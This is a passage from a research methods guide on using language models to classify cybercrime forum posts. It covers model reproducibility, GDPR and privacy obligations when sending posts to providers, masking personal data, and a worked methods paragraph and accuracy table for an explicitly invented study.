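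If the model is no longer available, readers can recalculate every count as long as the study shares the model's original labels. If it also shares the human codes and each post's chance of being selected for human coding, readers can check the accuracy figures and the correction for the model's errors. They still can't confirm that the model produced those labels or use it to code new posts.

Open-weight models avoid most of this problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, so researchers can keep a copy and run it years later. Some evidence suggests that their results also vary less over time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a test in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling had models and crowd workers repeat the same tasks over several months. The models' results varied more than the crowd workers' did, except that the results of a Llama model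 the researchers had installed themselves varied less. The test was somewhat biased against the models because it compared several of them with a single pool of workers.

Even a saved model may give different labels from one run to the next. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose running it repeatedly and counting a replication as successful if its score falls within a range set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. In three runs on political advertisements, the open-weight model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, so that range would be about 0.511 to 0.515. Three runs are too few to estimate the range well, and an F1 of 0.51 is poor even if it varies little between runs.

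The main argument against choosing a model for repeatability alone is that repeatable labels are no use if they are wrong. The small open model that sorted the vibe-coding threads, for example, got nearly all the detailed categories wrong. If an open-weight model passes the validation tests, researchers should prefer it. If only a closed model passes, they can use it, save all its answers and run an open-weight model on the same posts for comparison.

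### Sending criminal posts to a company

Using a hosted model means giving the posts to another organisation. Posts from a criminal forum may contain stolen passwords, victims' addresses or accusations against named people. GUIDE-LLM has researchers report what they removed from the posts, where the provider stored the posts, and whether it could keep them or use them for training. According to its notes, some providers may log or inspect prompts even if they don't train on them.

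In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, including data that people have made public. According to Törnberg, researchers may need a data processing agreement with the model provider, they should send no more data than the task requires, and transfers outside the European Economic Area need adequate protection. Article 10 of the GDPR separately restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences, and it could cover some forum posts. Researchers should get advice from their ethics committee and data protection officer before they send any data.

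Törnberg also recommends getting explicit consent for analysis by a language model. Consent is rarely possible to get on a criminal forum, where users hide their identities and contacting them could be dangerous. It is even harder to get with a leaked database like the one Hoheisel and colleagues used. Without consent, researchers need another legal basis and an ethical justification, and their paper should explain both. The fact that a post was public isn't enough by itself, because its author probably didn't expect a model to extract information from everything they had written. Copyright and the website's terms can also limit what researchers may send to a model.

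Removing usernames helps, but anyone who can search the forum may still find a post's author from a distinctive sentence. Replacing each private detail with a placeholder for its type, such as EMAIL or PASSWORD, is safer than deleting it. Without placeholders, a post that offers 500 email addresses with passwords would be hard to recognise as a sale of stolen accounts. Researchers should mask the validation sample in the same way, since masking can change the model's labels.

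Running an open-weight model locally keeps the posts away from a provider, but it doesn't determine whether the researchers may hold or analyse them. Publishing a full log would also release every post, so researchers can instead publish the labels and post numbers and keep the text under controlled access.

### A model methods paragraph

The study below and its model, Heron-32B, are invented. The researchers want to know how many posts on an electronics forum report fraud or warn others about it.

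> Between 3 and 5 October 2026, we used Heron-32B (version of 12 August 2026, 8-bit) to code all 40,000 posts from 2025 for victim reports and warnings. We ran it on our own server at temperature 0, with one post per request and no extra training, memory, web access or system-wide instructions. Appendix A contains the prompt and five earlier versions, which we tested on 150 posts from 2024. We replaced usernames and contact details with placeholders, and our ethics committee approved the study. Before the full run, we drew 2,000 posts at random. Two trained coders coded them all without seeing each other's codes or the model's, then settled their differences. We had decided to use a code only if its precision was at least 60% and its recall at least 75%, and both codes qualified. The script accepted only valid labels and retried other answers once, which left 320 posts (0.8%) without a label.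 People coded these, finding 61 victim reports and 40 warnings, and we used their codes in the totals. We used the model's labels for the other posts without further review. Victim reports made up 5.8% of posts before correction and 5.2% (95% interval 4.6% to 5.8%) after a weighted correction with the 2,000 human codes. With a second model's labels, the corrected share was 5.3% (4.6% to 6.0%). Our code, prompts, model outputs and human codes are in a public archive, without the text of the posts. We have no ties to AI companies.

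The paper would print the results for each category beside this:

| | Victim report | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by humans, of 2,000 posts | 100 | 160 |
| Marked by the model | 108 | 200 |
| Marked by both | 81 | 136 |
| Precision (95% interval) | 75% (66% to 82%) | 68% (61% to 74%) |
| Recall (95% interval) | 81% (72% to 87%) | 85% (79% to 90%) |
| Kappa between the two humans, before discussion | 0.81 | 0.75 |
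| Average kappa between the model and each human | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Share of all posts before correction | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| Share of all posts after correction (95% interval) | 5.2% (4.6% to 5.8%) | 8.1% (7.3% to 8.9%) |

Readers can recalculate precision and recall from the first three rows. Recall here counts an unlabelled post as a miss. The number of unlabelled posts also matters, because 19% of them were victim reports, compared with 5% of the random sample. If the researchers had dropped those posts without saying so, readers couldn't have known that the model was more likely to leave victim reports, the posts being studied, unlabelled.

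### A published study against the checklist

In 2024, two years before the checklist appeared, Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues published a test of GPT-3.5 on three cybercrime forums. Their paper still does well on several of the checklist's items.

The researchers are clear about the purpose, the human oversight and the instructions to the model. Some of the researchers worked for the company that supplied the data, which readers can take into account.

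They also disclosed weaknesses in their validation, including the extra conversations that inflate recall and the summaries that the coders read first. They published the counts for each yes-or-no code, so readers can see which codes the model did badly on despite its high average accuracy.

A researcher completing the form for the same study today would also have to report which dated snapshot of the model they used, because "GPT-3.5" refers to several. They would have to explain what they did with usernames and other private details before sending conversations to the company that hosted the model.

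A paper can disclose a good deal and still have a weak design, but disclosure lets readers find the weakness and sometimes correct it. *DarkGram*, by contrast, reports so little about its GPT-4 check that nobody can judge it.
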